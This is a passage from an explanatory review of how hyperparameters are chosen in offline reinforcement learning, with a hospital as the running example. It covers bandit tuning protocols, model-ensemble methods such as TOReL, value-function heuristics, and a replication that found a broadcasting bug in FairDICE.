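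These results are promising, but Jackson and colleagues chose the components of TD3-AWR because ReBRAC and IQL had done best on these nine datasets, and then tested the combination on the same nine. The protocol counts the episodes a user uses to choose a policy, but not those that helped the researchers decide which algorithm to build.

### Where the curves flatter or mislead

For the existing algorithms, Jackson and colleagues took the search ranges from the original papers, whose researchers had often developed them on D4RL. A score after five episodes therefore also depends on all the earlier episodes that showed which ranges work. By their count, the ReBRAC paper had covered all five kinds of task in the comparison and the IQL paper four, which may have helped these two algorithms lead. Familiarity with the tasks was not enough by itself, since the CQL paper had also covered four and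 CQL did not lead.

A hospital would have no hyperparameter ranges that others had already developed on its patients. Its results may be closer to the poor ones that model-based methods got on tasks other than the running robots, because nobody had adjusted the methods' ranges to those tasks either.

The number of candidates affects the results too. With eight policies, even unlimited testing can find only the best of eight. An algorithm that produces an excellent policy once in 20 tries would benefit from more candidates if the user had enough test episodes, while an algorithm with many distractors would do worse. Jackson and colleagues used eight throughout and encourage others to try different numbers.

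The choice of bandit could matter as much. UCB rules are designed to collect high returns while learning, which suits a hospital that switches between policies already in use. In a trial before deployment, only the final choice affects the score. The classical rule also explores heavily. After 200 episodes spread evenly over eight policies, its square-root exploration bonus is still about 0.65, or 65 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the bandit keeps returning to policies that are clearly worse. *Unifloral*, by Jackson, Berdica and Liesen, gives an example in which the strength of exploration is a setting with a value of 2.0. Another value, or a rule designed to find the best policy, could change which algorithm looks better after 20 or 50 episodes. *Unifloral* lets researchers supply their own tuning rule as part of a method.

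The 95% confidence intervals around the curves come from 500 searches that all reuse the same 20 trained policies, and two draws of eight share 3.2 policies on average. Running more searches would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how the algorithm would perform with 20 newly trained policies.

Li and colleagues found that a high score on Hopper's medium dataset, one of the nine, does not necessarily depend on the reward.

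### An earlier bandit and a later use of the protocol

Konyushova and colleagues had already used a bandit to choose among offline policies in *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021). Jackson and colleagues describe it as an extension of the offline selection studied by Paine and colleagues, with a UCB-based bandit for the online phase. The method starts from off-policy estimates, so the first episodes need not go to random candidates. It also uses similarities between policies. An episode with one policy provides information about others that act almost the same way, so the user can run fewer episodes. The default bandit in the newer protocol starts with no such information, which makes it easier to reproduce but probably less efficient than a careful user would be.

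In 2026, Fellows and colleagues used the newer bandit as the online baseline for a method that tunes from logged data alone. One of them, Uljad Berdica, had also worked on the protocol.

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, applied the protocol to a new algorithm. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a policy has to reach whatever goal the user specifies. Their algorithm, BGP, plans a route through landmarks and avoids places from which the outcome is unpredictable. They tested its tuning cost in a maze where a four-legged robot can fall into one of two holes and reappear at one of three exits at random. They trained 16 policies for each of 60 configurations and simulated searches with the bandit:

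| Test episodes | 1 | 5 | 13 | 35 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate (%) | 65 | 71 | 76 | 80 | 83 | 84 |
| 95% interval | 12–88 | 30–88 | 50–88 | 62–88 | 63–88 | 67–88 |

Bae and colleagues point out that 65% after a single episode already beats three rival methods tuned for this task, which reached 53%, 42% and 39%. But one episode cannot guide a choice, because the bandit has run only one candidate, which is its best so far by default. The 65% is therefore the average for an arbitrary configuration from the grid, and the interval shows that an unlucky user could get 12%.

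The figure is still impressive, because an untuned version of BGP beats tuned rivals on average. But BGP has one of its largest leads in this maze. In a bigger maze without teleporting holes, the best BGP configuration reached 88% and the strongest rival 78%, so an arbitrary BGP configuration might well lose. Bae and colleagues report this kind of curve for one dataset and did not apply the same procedure to the rivals.

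BGP's success rate on the teleporting maze is 90% in the main results, which use the best configuration that Bae and colleagues found. A user who could spend only 200 test episodes on tuning would get 84% on average, and one with only five would get 71%.

### Sharing a budget between choosing and training

A user who is allowed to run policies in the environment can use the episodes to measure policies or to improve them through further learning. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between these two uses.

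They trained 16 candidates on each of 16 running-robot datasets, using four algorithms with two batch sizes and two learning rates. In each round, their method trains one policy on 10,000 new steps and tests it for another 10,000. It then fits a simple time-series model to the policy's scores, simulates 100 possible futures, and takes the 95th percentile as an optimistic forecast. The policy with the best forecast is trained in the next round. At the start, off-policy estimates determine the order.

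Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the best policy that any candidate could have become within the budget. That maximum rises with the budget, so some scores fall from one column to the next:

| Use of the budget | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None: deploy the policy with the highest off-policy estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Spend everything on training that policy further | 36.7 | 55.0 |
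| Spend everything on testing all 16, then deploy the best | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Alternate between training and testing | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| Best of the 16 before further training, known in hindsight | 79.0 | 75.3 |

Testing alone worked very well. With 160,000 steps, each candidate ran for at least ten full episodes, and the chosen policy came within half a point of the best available. Off-policy estimates were a poor substitute for testing. Further training did not reliably improve a bad choice and sometimes made the policy worse.

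The alternating method beat testing alone by 6.5 points, but more than half of that lead comes from Hopper's random dataset, where it scored 62.1 and testing alone scored 3.8. Every candidate on that dataset performed poorly before further training. Across the other 15 datasets, the lead averages about three points, and testing alone did slightly better on six of them. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of spending half the budget finding the best candidate and the other half training it.

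*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) extended the work to 23 datasets and a budget of a million steps. It drops the off-policy estimates as too inaccurate and forecasts each policy's progress by fitting a straight line to its latest scores. The new method averaged 82.3, compared with 64.3 for training one randomly chosen candidate and 63.1 for dividing the budget equally among all 16. It did worst on the four-legged Ant and on Swimmer, a three-link swimming robot. Policies there can go a long time without visible progress, and the method may use up its budget looking for one that improves.

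A budget of a million steps is as large as most of the logged datasets in the study. The best candidates averaged only 28.6 before the online phase. The results are relevant to a robotics team that can keep training its robots, but much less relevant to a hospital.

The forecasting method has its own hyperparameter, the number of recent scores it fits the line to. The paper gives this number as three for the main experiments, but its comparison of alternatives appears to use four as the reference. In that comparison, three scored 5.6 points lower on average, and numbers above four also scored slightly lower. If the researchers chose the number based on results in these environments, they spent test episodes that the budget does not include.

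## 2025 and 2026: choosing hyperparameters from logged data alone

Limiting the number of test episodes doesn't help a hospital that isn't allowed to run any. The hospital has to train several policies on its records, choose one using the same records, and use it on patients with no online evaluation. Jackson and colleagues call this the zero-shot setting. In the most ambitious attempt to make it work, Fellows and colleagues build several models of the environment from the logged data and choose the configuration whose policy performs best in those models.

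### Why choosing is hard

Researchers cannot measure a new policy's return from held-out data. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) can estimate it, but FQE also has hyperparameters to tune. A researcher who picks them by comparing FQE's estimates with returns measured in a simulator still needs the simulator, but to tune the estimator instead of the policy.

Liu and colleagues, who also ran the Atari tests mentioned earlier, proved that ranking policies needs as much data in the worst case as estimating their returns. To see why, suppose that returns lie between 0 and 100 and that some method can always find the better of two options from logged data. A researcher uses it to compare the new policy with an artificial option that is known to return exactly 50. If the method picks the policy, the researcher next compares the policy with an option that returns 75, and otherwise with one that returns 25.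 Each comparison halves the range of possible returns, so seven comparisons narrow the policy's return to within a point. A method that always chooses correctly can therefore also estimate returns, so it cannot need much less data than estimation does.

Real candidates are often easier to separate than this, because some of them are broken. But a selection method that does well with little data must rely on some assumption about the data or the environment, and it fails when that assumption is wrong.

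### Splitting the log, or building a model from it

In 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed splitting a dataset into two parts, training a policy from each configuration on one part, and estimating its return on the other with off-policy evaluation. They repeat this over many random splits and choose the configuration with the best average. Repetition matters most for small datasets, where a few unusual patient recoveries can make one configuration look good in a single split. It does not remove estimator errors that occur in every split, such as overrating a drug that no physician in the dataset prescribed.

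Wang and colleagues, in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, instead learn a model of the environment from logged data and tune hyperparameters in it. This "calibration model" only needs to rank configurations correctly. The method chooses hyperparameters for agents that keep learning online after deployment. They tested it only on simple simulated tasks.

### Many models of one environment

Fellows and colleagues also learn the environment's dynamics, but they train several networks. Each network takes a state and an action and predicts a probability distribution for the reward and the change in state. The networks have the same structure but start from different random values, so their predictions tend to be similar where the log has many examples and to differ where it has few. For the simulated robots, Fellows and colleagues train ten networks and keep the eight that best predict held-back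 data. They treat these eight as samples from a Bayesian posterior, the range of environments that remain plausible given the log.

A useful set of models should be accurate, and the differences between them should reflect how wrong they might be. The posterior information loss (PIL) measures both. If $P^\star(s,a)$ is the true distribution of the reward and next state, and $P_\theta(s,a)$ is the prediction of model $\theta$, then

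$$\text{PIL}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^\star(s,a)\,\|\,P_\theta(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is zero if a prediction is perfect and grows as the model gives lower probabilities to what happens. If 80% of patients recover on a drug and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is about 0.09. The inner average is over the states and actions that would occur under policy $\pi$ in the real environment, with more weight on early ones because an early error affects every later prediction.

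For models that predict normal distributions, the PIL is the squared error of the models' average prediction plus the spread of the individual models around that average. Fellows and colleagues look for settings that make this sum small and its two terms about equal. If the average prediction of tomorrow's blood pressure is typically 8 points off but the models differ from one another by only 1 point, the small spread is not evidence that the predictions are accurate.

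### From model error to regret

The case for minimising the PIL rests on a theorem about regret, which here means the best possible return minus the return of the learned policy, both in the real environment. For the policy that does best on average across the posterior,

$$\text{regret} \le 2R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi \sqrt{1-\exp\left(-\frac{\text{PIL}_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right)}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

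$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible regret. The bound shrinks to zero with the PIL, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it falls below $R_{\max}$, and so becomes informative, only when the PIL is under about 0.0029. The model that predicted 60% recovery instead of 80% has a PIL about 30 times that high, and one that predicted 77% would fall just under the threshold. Guaranteeing that regret is at most a tenth of $R_{\max}$ requires a PIL of about 0.000025. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer models with a lower PIL, but in practice a hospital will rarely be able to use it to judge how good its policy is.

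A second theorem shows that, under standard statistical assumptions, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a log of $N$ steps, which is the best possible rate for models of this kind. Fellows and colleagues plot the bound and find a long plateau before it falls, so it guarantees nothing for a log below some minimum size. The plateau is longer for models with more parameters and for discount factors closer to 1, and its length depends on constants that nobody knows in practice. Fellows and colleagues accept that such bounds are of little use for judging a particular dataset.

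The PIL in the theorem also differs from the one a researcher can compute. The theorem concerns the states a policy would visit and takes the worst policy, while the computed version measures error on a held-back tenth of the log. A hospital's models could predict the held-back records almost perfectly and still be wrong about a treatment that those records do not contain. Fellows and colleagues expect the models to disagree in such cases, which would warn the user. That is plausible, but networks with the same structure and data can also make the same mistake.

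### SOReL and TOReL

The method first uses the PIL to choose the settings of the models, then uses predicted returns to choose the settings of the algorithm that trains the policy. For each candidate policy, a researcher runs simulated episodes in models drawn from the ensemble and takes the median return. Suppose a policy earns 48, 52, 55, 57, 60, 61, 63 and 240 in eight models. The last figure probably comes from a flaw in one model that the policy exploits. It raises the mean to 79.5, while the median is 58.5. The spread of the returns shows how uncertain the prediction is.

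Fellows and colleagues use this signal in two ways. SOReL (Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning) is a complete algorithm that trains a policy with memory across all the sampled models, so the policy can adapt to whichever one the real environment resembles. It uses the median to forecast the real return. TOReL (Tuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning) chooses hyperparameters for existing algorithms, such as IQL and ReBRAC. Those algorithms don't train their policies to be robust across the models, so TOReL uses the median only to rank configurations, not to forecast their real returns.

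Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on two small control tasks and three running robots. They increased the amount of data step by step and compared the forecasts with real returns over three seeds. On HalfCheetah, the two terms of the PIL were far apart for small datasets, a sign that those forecasts were unreliable, but the forecasts became accurate with more data. On Hopper, the terms matched at every dataset size, but the range of predicted returns stayed wide.

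The forecasts had an average absolute error of 120 on HalfCheetah, compared with 470 for FQE, and 70 on Hopper, compared with 550. The HalfCheetah figures leave out the small datasets on which the PIL gave a warning. That is reasonable for users who would heed the warning, but it removes the cases in which SOReL was least reliable. The comparison also uses a version of the policy without memory, because FQE could not evaluate the full policy.

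When SOReL was wrong, it usually predicted too low a return. A hospital that wants to know whether a policy will beat its physicians should prefer such underestimates to FQE's overestimates.

### How well TOReL ranks configurations

Fellows and colleagues tested TOReL with four algorithms on eight datasets, three they recorded themselves and five from D4RL. For each pair of algorithm and dataset, they computed the correlation between the configurations' predicted and real returns. In the table, a correlation counts as strong if it is above 0.5 and statistically significant.

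| Algorithm | Configurations in the grid | Datasets | Strong positive correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 56 | 8 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| MOReL | 24 | 6 | 5 | −0.53 | 0.99 |
| MOPO | 6 | 6 | 4 | −0.68 | 1.00 |
| IQL | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

TOReL worked very well for ReBRAC and poorly for IQL. For MOReL on Walker2d's medium-replay dataset, the correlation was clearly negative, so the predictions tended to favour the worse configurations, and a user with only the logged data could not have detected this. The weak results for IQL may matter less than they seem to. If its nine configurations perform about equally well, the correlation will be low, but a wrong choice will reduce performance only slightly.

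On the ten pairs where Fellows and colleagues also tried four off-policy estimators, TOReL had a strong correlation on six. Of the estimators, FQE had a strong correlation on four pairs, and the other three on at most one each. FQE's correlation was slightly higher than TOReL's on three of the ten. The configurations selected by TOReL performed at least as well as those selected by any of the estimators. Fellows and colleagues trained each configuration only once, because the whole comparison already took about 2,000 runs, so small differences could be due to the random seed.

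Fellows and colleagues then asked how many steps in the test environment the bandit of Jackson and colleagues would need to match TOReL's choice for ReBRAC:

| Dataset | Steps the bandit needed |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 16,000 |
| Hopper | 36,000 |
| Pen | 7,700 |
| Hammer | 5,000 |
| Walker2d | not matched within the budget |

At 1,000 steps per episode, the bandit caught up with TOReL on HalfCheetah after about 16 episodes. A robotics team could easily run that many, and might well find something better than TOReL's choice by running more. In a hospital, 16 episodes would mean treating 16 patients with untested policies, so making an equally good choice from logged data alone would be a considerable achievement.

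The bandit does not start ahead on any dataset in this comparison, but the comparison covers only ReBRAC, the algorithm for which TOReL's predictions were most reliable. The result could have been much less favourable to TOReL with IQL, or with MOReL on Walker2d. The bandit may also have been at a disadvantage, because if it used its default of eight randomly drawn policies while TOReL considered the whole grid, some of its searches could never have found the best configuration.

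### Did test results shape the method?

TOReL selects hyperparameters without using test episodes, but much of its setup comes from work in simulators. Its search grids come from Jackson and colleagues and already reflect earlier work on D4RL. Its models are slightly modified from those in Jackson and colleagues' library. As in earlier model-based methods, the code contains a fixed rule for when a simulated episode ends, though Fellows and colleagues say the models could learn this rule instead.

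They also list one set of model settings for all the running robots and D4RL tasks, and in the SOReL experiments they kept these settings fixed as the data grew, to save computation. The experiments therefore show that predicted returns can rank configurations, but they provide little evidence on whether minimising the PIL finds good model settings, which is the use the theorem supports.

Fellows and colleagues chose SOReL's policy settings with one search per task, using a single seed and 200,000 steps of data from each robot. They then used the same settings for every other dataset size. The search used only logged data, but someone with a much smaller log could not have run it.

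The data were also favourable, because Fellows and colleagues recorded the running-robot datasets for SOReL to include poor, medium and expert behaviour, which the method needs if the user has no prior knowledge to add. Hospital records would rarely contain much deliberately poor care. Most D4RL datasets cover a narrower range of behaviour, and TOReL's two clearest failures on D4RL, with MOReL on Walker2d and MOPO on HalfCheetah, were both on these narrower datasets.

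None of this is tuning on the reported scores, but it means a hospital would have to find its own grid, model settings and rule for when a stay ends, and could not check any of them as the designers could.

### Reading the value function

The value function that an algorithm has already learned provides a signal that takes much less computation to obtain. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) trains a policy inside a deliberately unfavourable model of the environment, and it tunes this algorithm twice, once with online evaluation and once without. The offline version adds the average estimated value at the end of training to the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations. It then chooses the configuration with the lowest total, on the reasoning that a good offline value function should be cautious and stable. Online tuning gave better performance.

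A study of city buses uses almost the opposite rule. Buses that start evenly spaced tend to bunch, because a late bus meets more waiting passengers and falls further behind. Operators can prevent this by briefly holding some buses at stops. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) learn when to hold a bus from records of buses that nobody held. They treat an unusually slow trip between two stops as if the bus had waited at the first one.

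To choose hyperparameters, they ranked the policies by average estimated value in the last round of training. They checked the ranking in a simulator of a 43-stop loop route in Chengdu, running each policy for 100 morning rush hours. The rank correlation with actual returns was 0.67. The policies fell into two clear groups, those that had learned to control the buses and those that had not, and the estimated values separated the groups well.

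Finding the best policy within the good group was harder. These are the five policies with the highest estimated values and the best one in the whole search. Lower variation in the gaps between buses is better, and so is less holding:

| Policy | Variation in gaps (seconds) | Average holding time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 125 | 15 |
| Ranked second | 111 | 18 |
| Ranked third | 117 | 17 |
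| Ranked fourth | 98 | 28 |
| Ranked fifth | 113 | 44 |
| Best in the search | 96 | 28 |

The fourth-ranked policy is almost as good as the best. The top-ranked policy has 30% more variation than the best, though it holds buses for about half as long. A company that deployed only the top-ranked policy would get a useful controller but not the most regular service. Shen and colleagues suggest running the top five on real routes and keeping the best, which is the workflow of Paine and colleagues. This is safe enough for buses, but the final choice then depends on real trials as well as logged data.

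The paper's main results did not use this procedure. Shen and colleagues tuned an online version of their algorithm by its simulated return, over a grid of 576 configurations, and used the best settings for the offline version. They also used simulated returns to choose the one important setting that only the offline version has, which controls how slow trips turn into holding times. The finding that the offline method performs about as well as the online one therefore depends on a simulator, even though the offline method's training does not.

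*RAMBO-RL* treats a low value as a good sign because a value function may overrate unfamiliar actions. In the bus data, by contrast, a higher value was more likely to mean that the policy had learned something, because most of the recorded service was poor and every value function underestimated the actual return. Each rule suits its own setting, but a new user cannot tell from the log which setting applies. Shen and colleagues knew that their estimates were too low from comparing them with the simulated returns.

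### Checking a value function against its own equation

A correct value function satisfies the Bellman equation on average, so researchers can check how closely each candidate satisfies it. Paine and colleagues found that the temporal-difference error, which squares the gap between the equation's two sides at each logged step, worked badly for this.

Part of the reason is randomness. Suppose a treatment leads half of the patients to a good state, from which they always recover, and half to a bad state, from which they never do. Recovery is worth 1, and there is no discounting. The correct values are then 0.5 for the treatment, 1 for the good state and 0 for the bad one. At the first step, the value changes from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, so the squared gap is 0.25 for every patient, and at the second step it is 0. A value function that assigns 0.5 to the treatment and both states has a gap of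 0 at the first step and 0.25 at the second. The totals are equal, so the test gives a perfect value function the same score as one that values good and bad states equally.

A better test would average the gap over all possible outcomes before squaring it, but a log usually contains only one outcome for each state. Duality avoids this problem by turning the squared average into a maximisation over a second function, which a researcher can fit to single outcomes. *Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes an offline validation score called DRE for choosing among value functions. DRE has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning that, with high probability, the selected candidate is close to the best one available.

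DRE also works with value-based forms of off-policy evaluation, so it could help choose the settings of an estimator such as FQE, a problem the earlier methods left open. Liu and colleagues had shown that selection based on this kind of error can need less data than off-policy evaluation, though only under stronger conditions. However, the guarantee concerns the value function, and a hospital has to choose a policy. The most accurate value function among the candidates may be that of a mediocre policy.

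### A water treatment plant

All these tests of selection used simulators. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, applied the calibration models of Wang and colleagues to a real water treatment plant in Alberta, Canada. Their agent predicts future readings from pressure, temperature and cloudiness sensors but does not control anything. The task was to choose the agent's learning rate.

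Because the agent's predictions do not affect the plant, replaying held-back data shows exactly how each learning rate would have performed. Replaying hospital records can't do this for a policy that changes the treatment, because the records only show how patients responded to the treatment they received.

Coblin and colleagues compared two neural networks with two nearest-neighbour models, which look up the most similar moments in the log and continue from there. A nearest-neighbour model can only produce readings that the plant has recorded, so it cannot drift into impossible ones. In simulations of 30,000 steps, the neural networks usually broke down after 50 to 100 steps and ranked the learning rates poorly. The nearest-neighbour models generally ranked them correctly, although their accuracy varied between sensors. To be cautious, Coblin and colleagues built five versions of each model,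 leaving out a different part of the log each time, and judged every learning rate by its worst rank.

The failure of the neural networks is a reason for caution about methods like TOReL, which also run long simulations in learned networks, but it is not direct evidence against them. TOReL uses an ensemble of networks and checks their errors, and simulated robots are less noisy than a plant with 142 usable sensor signals. However, the theory behind TOReL does not show that its success on simulated robots will carry over to data from such a plant.

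The nearest-neighbour models failed when conditions changed. Coblin and colleagues trained an agent on six months of data, built a model from another six, and used it to choose the agent's learning rate after deployment. In the first test period, soon after the logged data ended, small learning rates worked best because little had changed. By July, the smallest rates did badly and the agent needed to adapt faster. In the model, similar intermediate rates did best throughout, so it reflected that conditions change but not how much they had changed in a given month. Starting the simulations from moments that resembled the test month, which would require future data, made little difference.

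## 2026: a replication finds behaviour cloning behind a method reported as stable

Choosing hyperparameters from logged data would matter much less if an algorithm worked about equally well with any reasonable setting. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, seemed to provide such an algorithm. It reported steady results while its main hyperparameter, $\beta$, varied by a factor of 10,000. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE* tried to reproduce the results and found a coding error that had kept $\beta$ from affecting the policy, so the program had been doing behaviour cloning on the simulated robots.

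### How FairDICE balances objectives

A hospital may want its patients to survive and also to suffer little pain, and these goals can conflict. FairDICE learns from logs that record a separate reward for each objective, and it looks for a policy that does reasonably well on all of them. Its usual target is Nash social welfare (NSW), the sum of the logarithms of the returns $J_i$ on the separate objectives:

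$$\text{NSW}(\pi) = \sum_i \log J_i(\pi).$$

Suppose one treatment policy has a return of 9 for survival and 1 for comfort, and another has 4 for each. The first has the higher total, 10 against 8, but the second has the higher NSW, 2.8 against 2.2.

Ordinary algorithms learn from one step at a time and cannot maximise this directly, because the logarithm applies to a total over many steps. FairDICE therefore learns a weight $\mu_i$ for each objective and adds up the weighted rewards. It also trains a critic $\nu(s)$, which estimates the value of each state. For every logged step it computes

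$$e = \sum_i \mu_i r_i + \gamma\,\nu(s') - \nu(s),$$

which is positive if the step turned out better than the critic expected. In the robot experiments, the step then gets an imitation weight

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 + e/\beta & \text{if } e \ge 0,\\ \exp(e/\beta) & \text{if } e < 0,\end{cases}$$

and the program rescales the weights in each training batch so that they average 1. The policy learns by imitating the logged actions, with more emphasis on steps that have higher weights. Formally, it maximises the average of $w \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The rewards affect the policy only through $w$.

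The hyperparameter $\beta$ controls how far the policy may depart from the log. Take a batch of two steps, one with $e = 0.5$ and one with $e = -0.5$. At $\beta = 10$ the rescaled weights are 1.05 and 0.95, which is almost plain imitation. At $\beta = 1$ they are 1.42 and 0.58. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are about 2 and 0, so the policy ignores the disappointing step. (The critic also changes with $\beta$, which makes the real weights harder to predict.)

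Kim and colleagues tested FairDICE on D4MORL, a version of the D4RL running-robot tasks with separate rewards for objectives such as speed and saving energy. They reported high NSW for values of $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 1. A single FairDICE policy also matched or beat the best results of three rival methods, each tried with 30 weightings of the objectives. Its returns lay on the rivals' Pareto front, meaning no rival policy did better on one objective without doing worse on another.

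This would have been very attractive to a hospital, because finding the best weighting for a rival method requires online evaluation, while FairDICE finds its own weights and apparently did not need a careful choice of $\beta$ either. The paper listed as a limitation that performance still depends on the hyperparameters that control how far the policy departs from the data, but its robot results suggested that the dependence was weak.

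### Every weight times every log-probability

The error was in the line of code that multiplies the imitation weights by the log-probabilities. Suppose a batch has two steps with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and the policy gives the two logged actions log-probabilities of −1 and −3. The weighted sum should be

$$1.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times (-3) = -3.$$

The released code multiplied every weight by every log-probability and added up all four products:

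$$1.5 \times (-1) + 1.5 \times (-3) + 0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times (-3) = -8.$$

This equals $(1.5 + 0.5) \times (-1 - 3)$. The program has already rescaled the weights to average 1, so the first bracket is always 2 in a batch of two. If the weights swap places, the correct sum changes from −3 to −5, but the code still gives −8. All logged actions therefore count equally, which is behaviour cloning. The critic and the objective weights continued to train but did not affect the policy.

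The program stored the weights as a column and the log-probabilities as a flat list. Numerical libraries have standard rules, called broadcasting, for combining arrays of different shapes. Under these rules, multiplying the column by the list produces a square table of products and no error message. Each batch in these experiments had 256 steps, so the code summed 65,536 products instead of 256.

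The same line works correctly in tasks with a few discrete actions, where the log-probabilities also come as a column. Adema and colleagues think the original team probably adapted its discrete code to continuous actions without accounting for the difference.

### Clues in the original results

When Adema and colleagues ran the released code, it closely reproduced the published FairDICE scores, so the published experiments had the same fault. They then tested whether $\beta$ had any effect, using seven values from 0.00001 to 10 with ten seeds each. They found no significant difference between the values on any of 12 datasets, with p-values from 0.17 to 0.93.

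Kim and colleagues wrote that NSW typically improved as $\beta$ decreased, because the algorithm then put more emphasis on welfare. On Swimmer they saw the opposite, and suggested that the data there were already so good that departing from them did harm. Both explanations are sensible accounts of how FairDICE should behave, but the trends were almost certainly noise, because $\beta$ could not affect the policy in that code and the replication's p-value for the same type of Swimmer data was 0.90.

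The code also contained a term, not mentioned in the paper, that keeps the critic smooth. Kim and colleagues told the replicators that they had left it out of the paper because they had noticed no meaningful effect. The critic had no influence on the policy, so changing it could hardly have made a difference.

The clearest clue was the contrast with the paper's discrete tasks, where the multiplication was correct and $\beta$ had a large effect on the results.

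### Why plain imitation did so well

Adema and colleagues offer several reasons why a program that only imitated the log could compete with the rival methods, one of which was itself a form of behaviour cloning. The logged policies had different preferences between the objectives but may have acted similarly, so imitating all of them together still gives coherent behaviour. The FairDICE code also used a learning rate that falls gradually during training and a particular way of setting the initial network weights. Both were necessary for its high scores, and the benchmark's plain behaviour cloning baseline lacked them.

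Some datasets come from "amateur" policies, which are expert policies with noise added to their actions. Imitation can average out this noise, as it did on NeoRL's noisy data. During tests, the program also used the mean of the policy's action distribution instead of sampling from it. Sampling made performance significantly worse.

The error also affected the claim, made by Kim and colleagues during peer review, that FairDICE copes with unbalanced data. Adema and colleagues ran a harsher version of that test with the released code. On HalfCheetah's expert data, they removed the 93% of recordings whose preference weights were even roughly balanced, and NSW fell only from 11.83 to 11.35. The result is valid for behaviour cloning on D4MORL, but it gives no information about FairDICE's method of balancing objectives.

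### The corrected algorithm

Adema and colleagues corrected the multiplication and repeated the test of $\beta$ with ten seeds per value and 100 evaluation episodes per seed. They also tried three strengths of the smoothness term, including zero. $\beta$ now made a significant difference in all 36 combinations of dataset and smoothness strength, and the p-value was below 0.001 in 35 of them.

The test measures how strongly the scores depended on $\beta$ by ranking all 70 runs and comparing the average ranks for its seven values. The statistic would be 67.6 if the scores for different values never overlapped. On HalfCheetah's amateur data it was between 62.0 and 66.9, so knowing $\beta$ was almost enough to place a run in the ranking.

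Most values of $\beta$ gave worse policies than standard behaviour cloning. A value of about 0.1 often worked, but Adema and colleagues found no clear rule for choosing $\beta$ that held even across these fairly similar datasets. On Hopper, the corrected algorithm did no better than behaviour cloning even after tuning. A hospital that trusted the original paper and picked an arbitrary value between 0.0001 and 1 would probably have ended up with a worse policy than if it had cloned its physicians' behaviour.

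The replicators compared the corrected algorithm with competing methods, using five seeds to choose the settings for each dataset and five held-out seeds to report scores. The corrected algorithm performed similarly to behaviour cloning on most datasets. On HalfCheetah's expert data, however, it had a significantly higher NSW than the released code and lay on the Pareto front. Weighting the logged actions can therefore help, at least on that dataset.

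That gain depends on online evaluation, because Adema and colleagues also chose $\beta$ by running policies in the simulator. The corrected algorithm had 21 possible combinations of seven $\beta$ values and three strengths of the smoothness term. In the released code, all seven values of $\beta$ amounted to the same method. If the search used 100 episodes per seed, as the test of $\beta$ did, comparing the 21 combinations took 10,500 episodes for each dataset.

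Adema and colleagues acknowledge that tuning without the environment is hard, but they cite Paine and colleagues as evidence that it can be done. Nobody has shown that tuning this way would find the right $\beta$ for HalfCheetah.

### What the replication confirmed

The theory and the discrete experiments held up much better. In one task, an agent starts in one of four rooms and can reach a goal in any of the other three, each of which counts as a separate objective. The log comes from an agent that moves at random. Kim and colleagues measured fairness with Jain's index,

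$$\frac{\left(\sum_i R_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i R_i^2},$$

where $R_i$ is the return on objective $i$ and $n$ is the number of objectives. It is 1 if all returns are equal and 1/3 if the agent only ever reaches one of three goals. They reported 0.996 for FairDICE, compared with 0.710 for the random agent and 0.500 for a policy that maximised the total return. FairDICE gave up very little for this, since its total return was 0.082 and the highest was 0.086.

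Adema and colleagues could not reproduce the results at first, because the public code lacked the discrete tasks and the paper left out important details. Their best attempt with a neural network reached an index of 0.86, and that required better data than a random agent provides. Kim and colleagues then sent their code, which used a table of action probabilities and a specialised optimisation program instead of a neural network. Adema and colleagues replicated the results exactly with this code.

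They also confirmed the effect of $\beta$ on randomly generated decision problems, averaging over 1,000 seeds. Low values let the policy depart from the logged behaviour and become fairer, while high values kept it closer to that behaviour. When they changed the four-room data so that 80% of the goal visits went to one goal, FairDICE corrected only part of the imbalance. Its fairness index peaked at about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 on balanced data.

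Adema and colleagues first wrote to the original team in mid-January 2026. By late February, Kim and colleagues had confirmed that the error was in both the published code and the unpublished code behind the continuous experiments. They said they were revising the code and the paper, and gave feedback on a draft of the replication. By early May, they had not released the revised code.

### Checking that a stable hyperparameter does something

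If a method scores the same at every setting of a hyperparameter, the component that the hyperparameter controls may have no effect. Researchers have little reason to check, because tuning is so difficult in offline RL that insensitivity to a hyperparameter counts as a strength. TD3+BC was also insensitive to small changes in its weight, but larger changes lowered its scores on some tasks, so the weight clearly had an effect.

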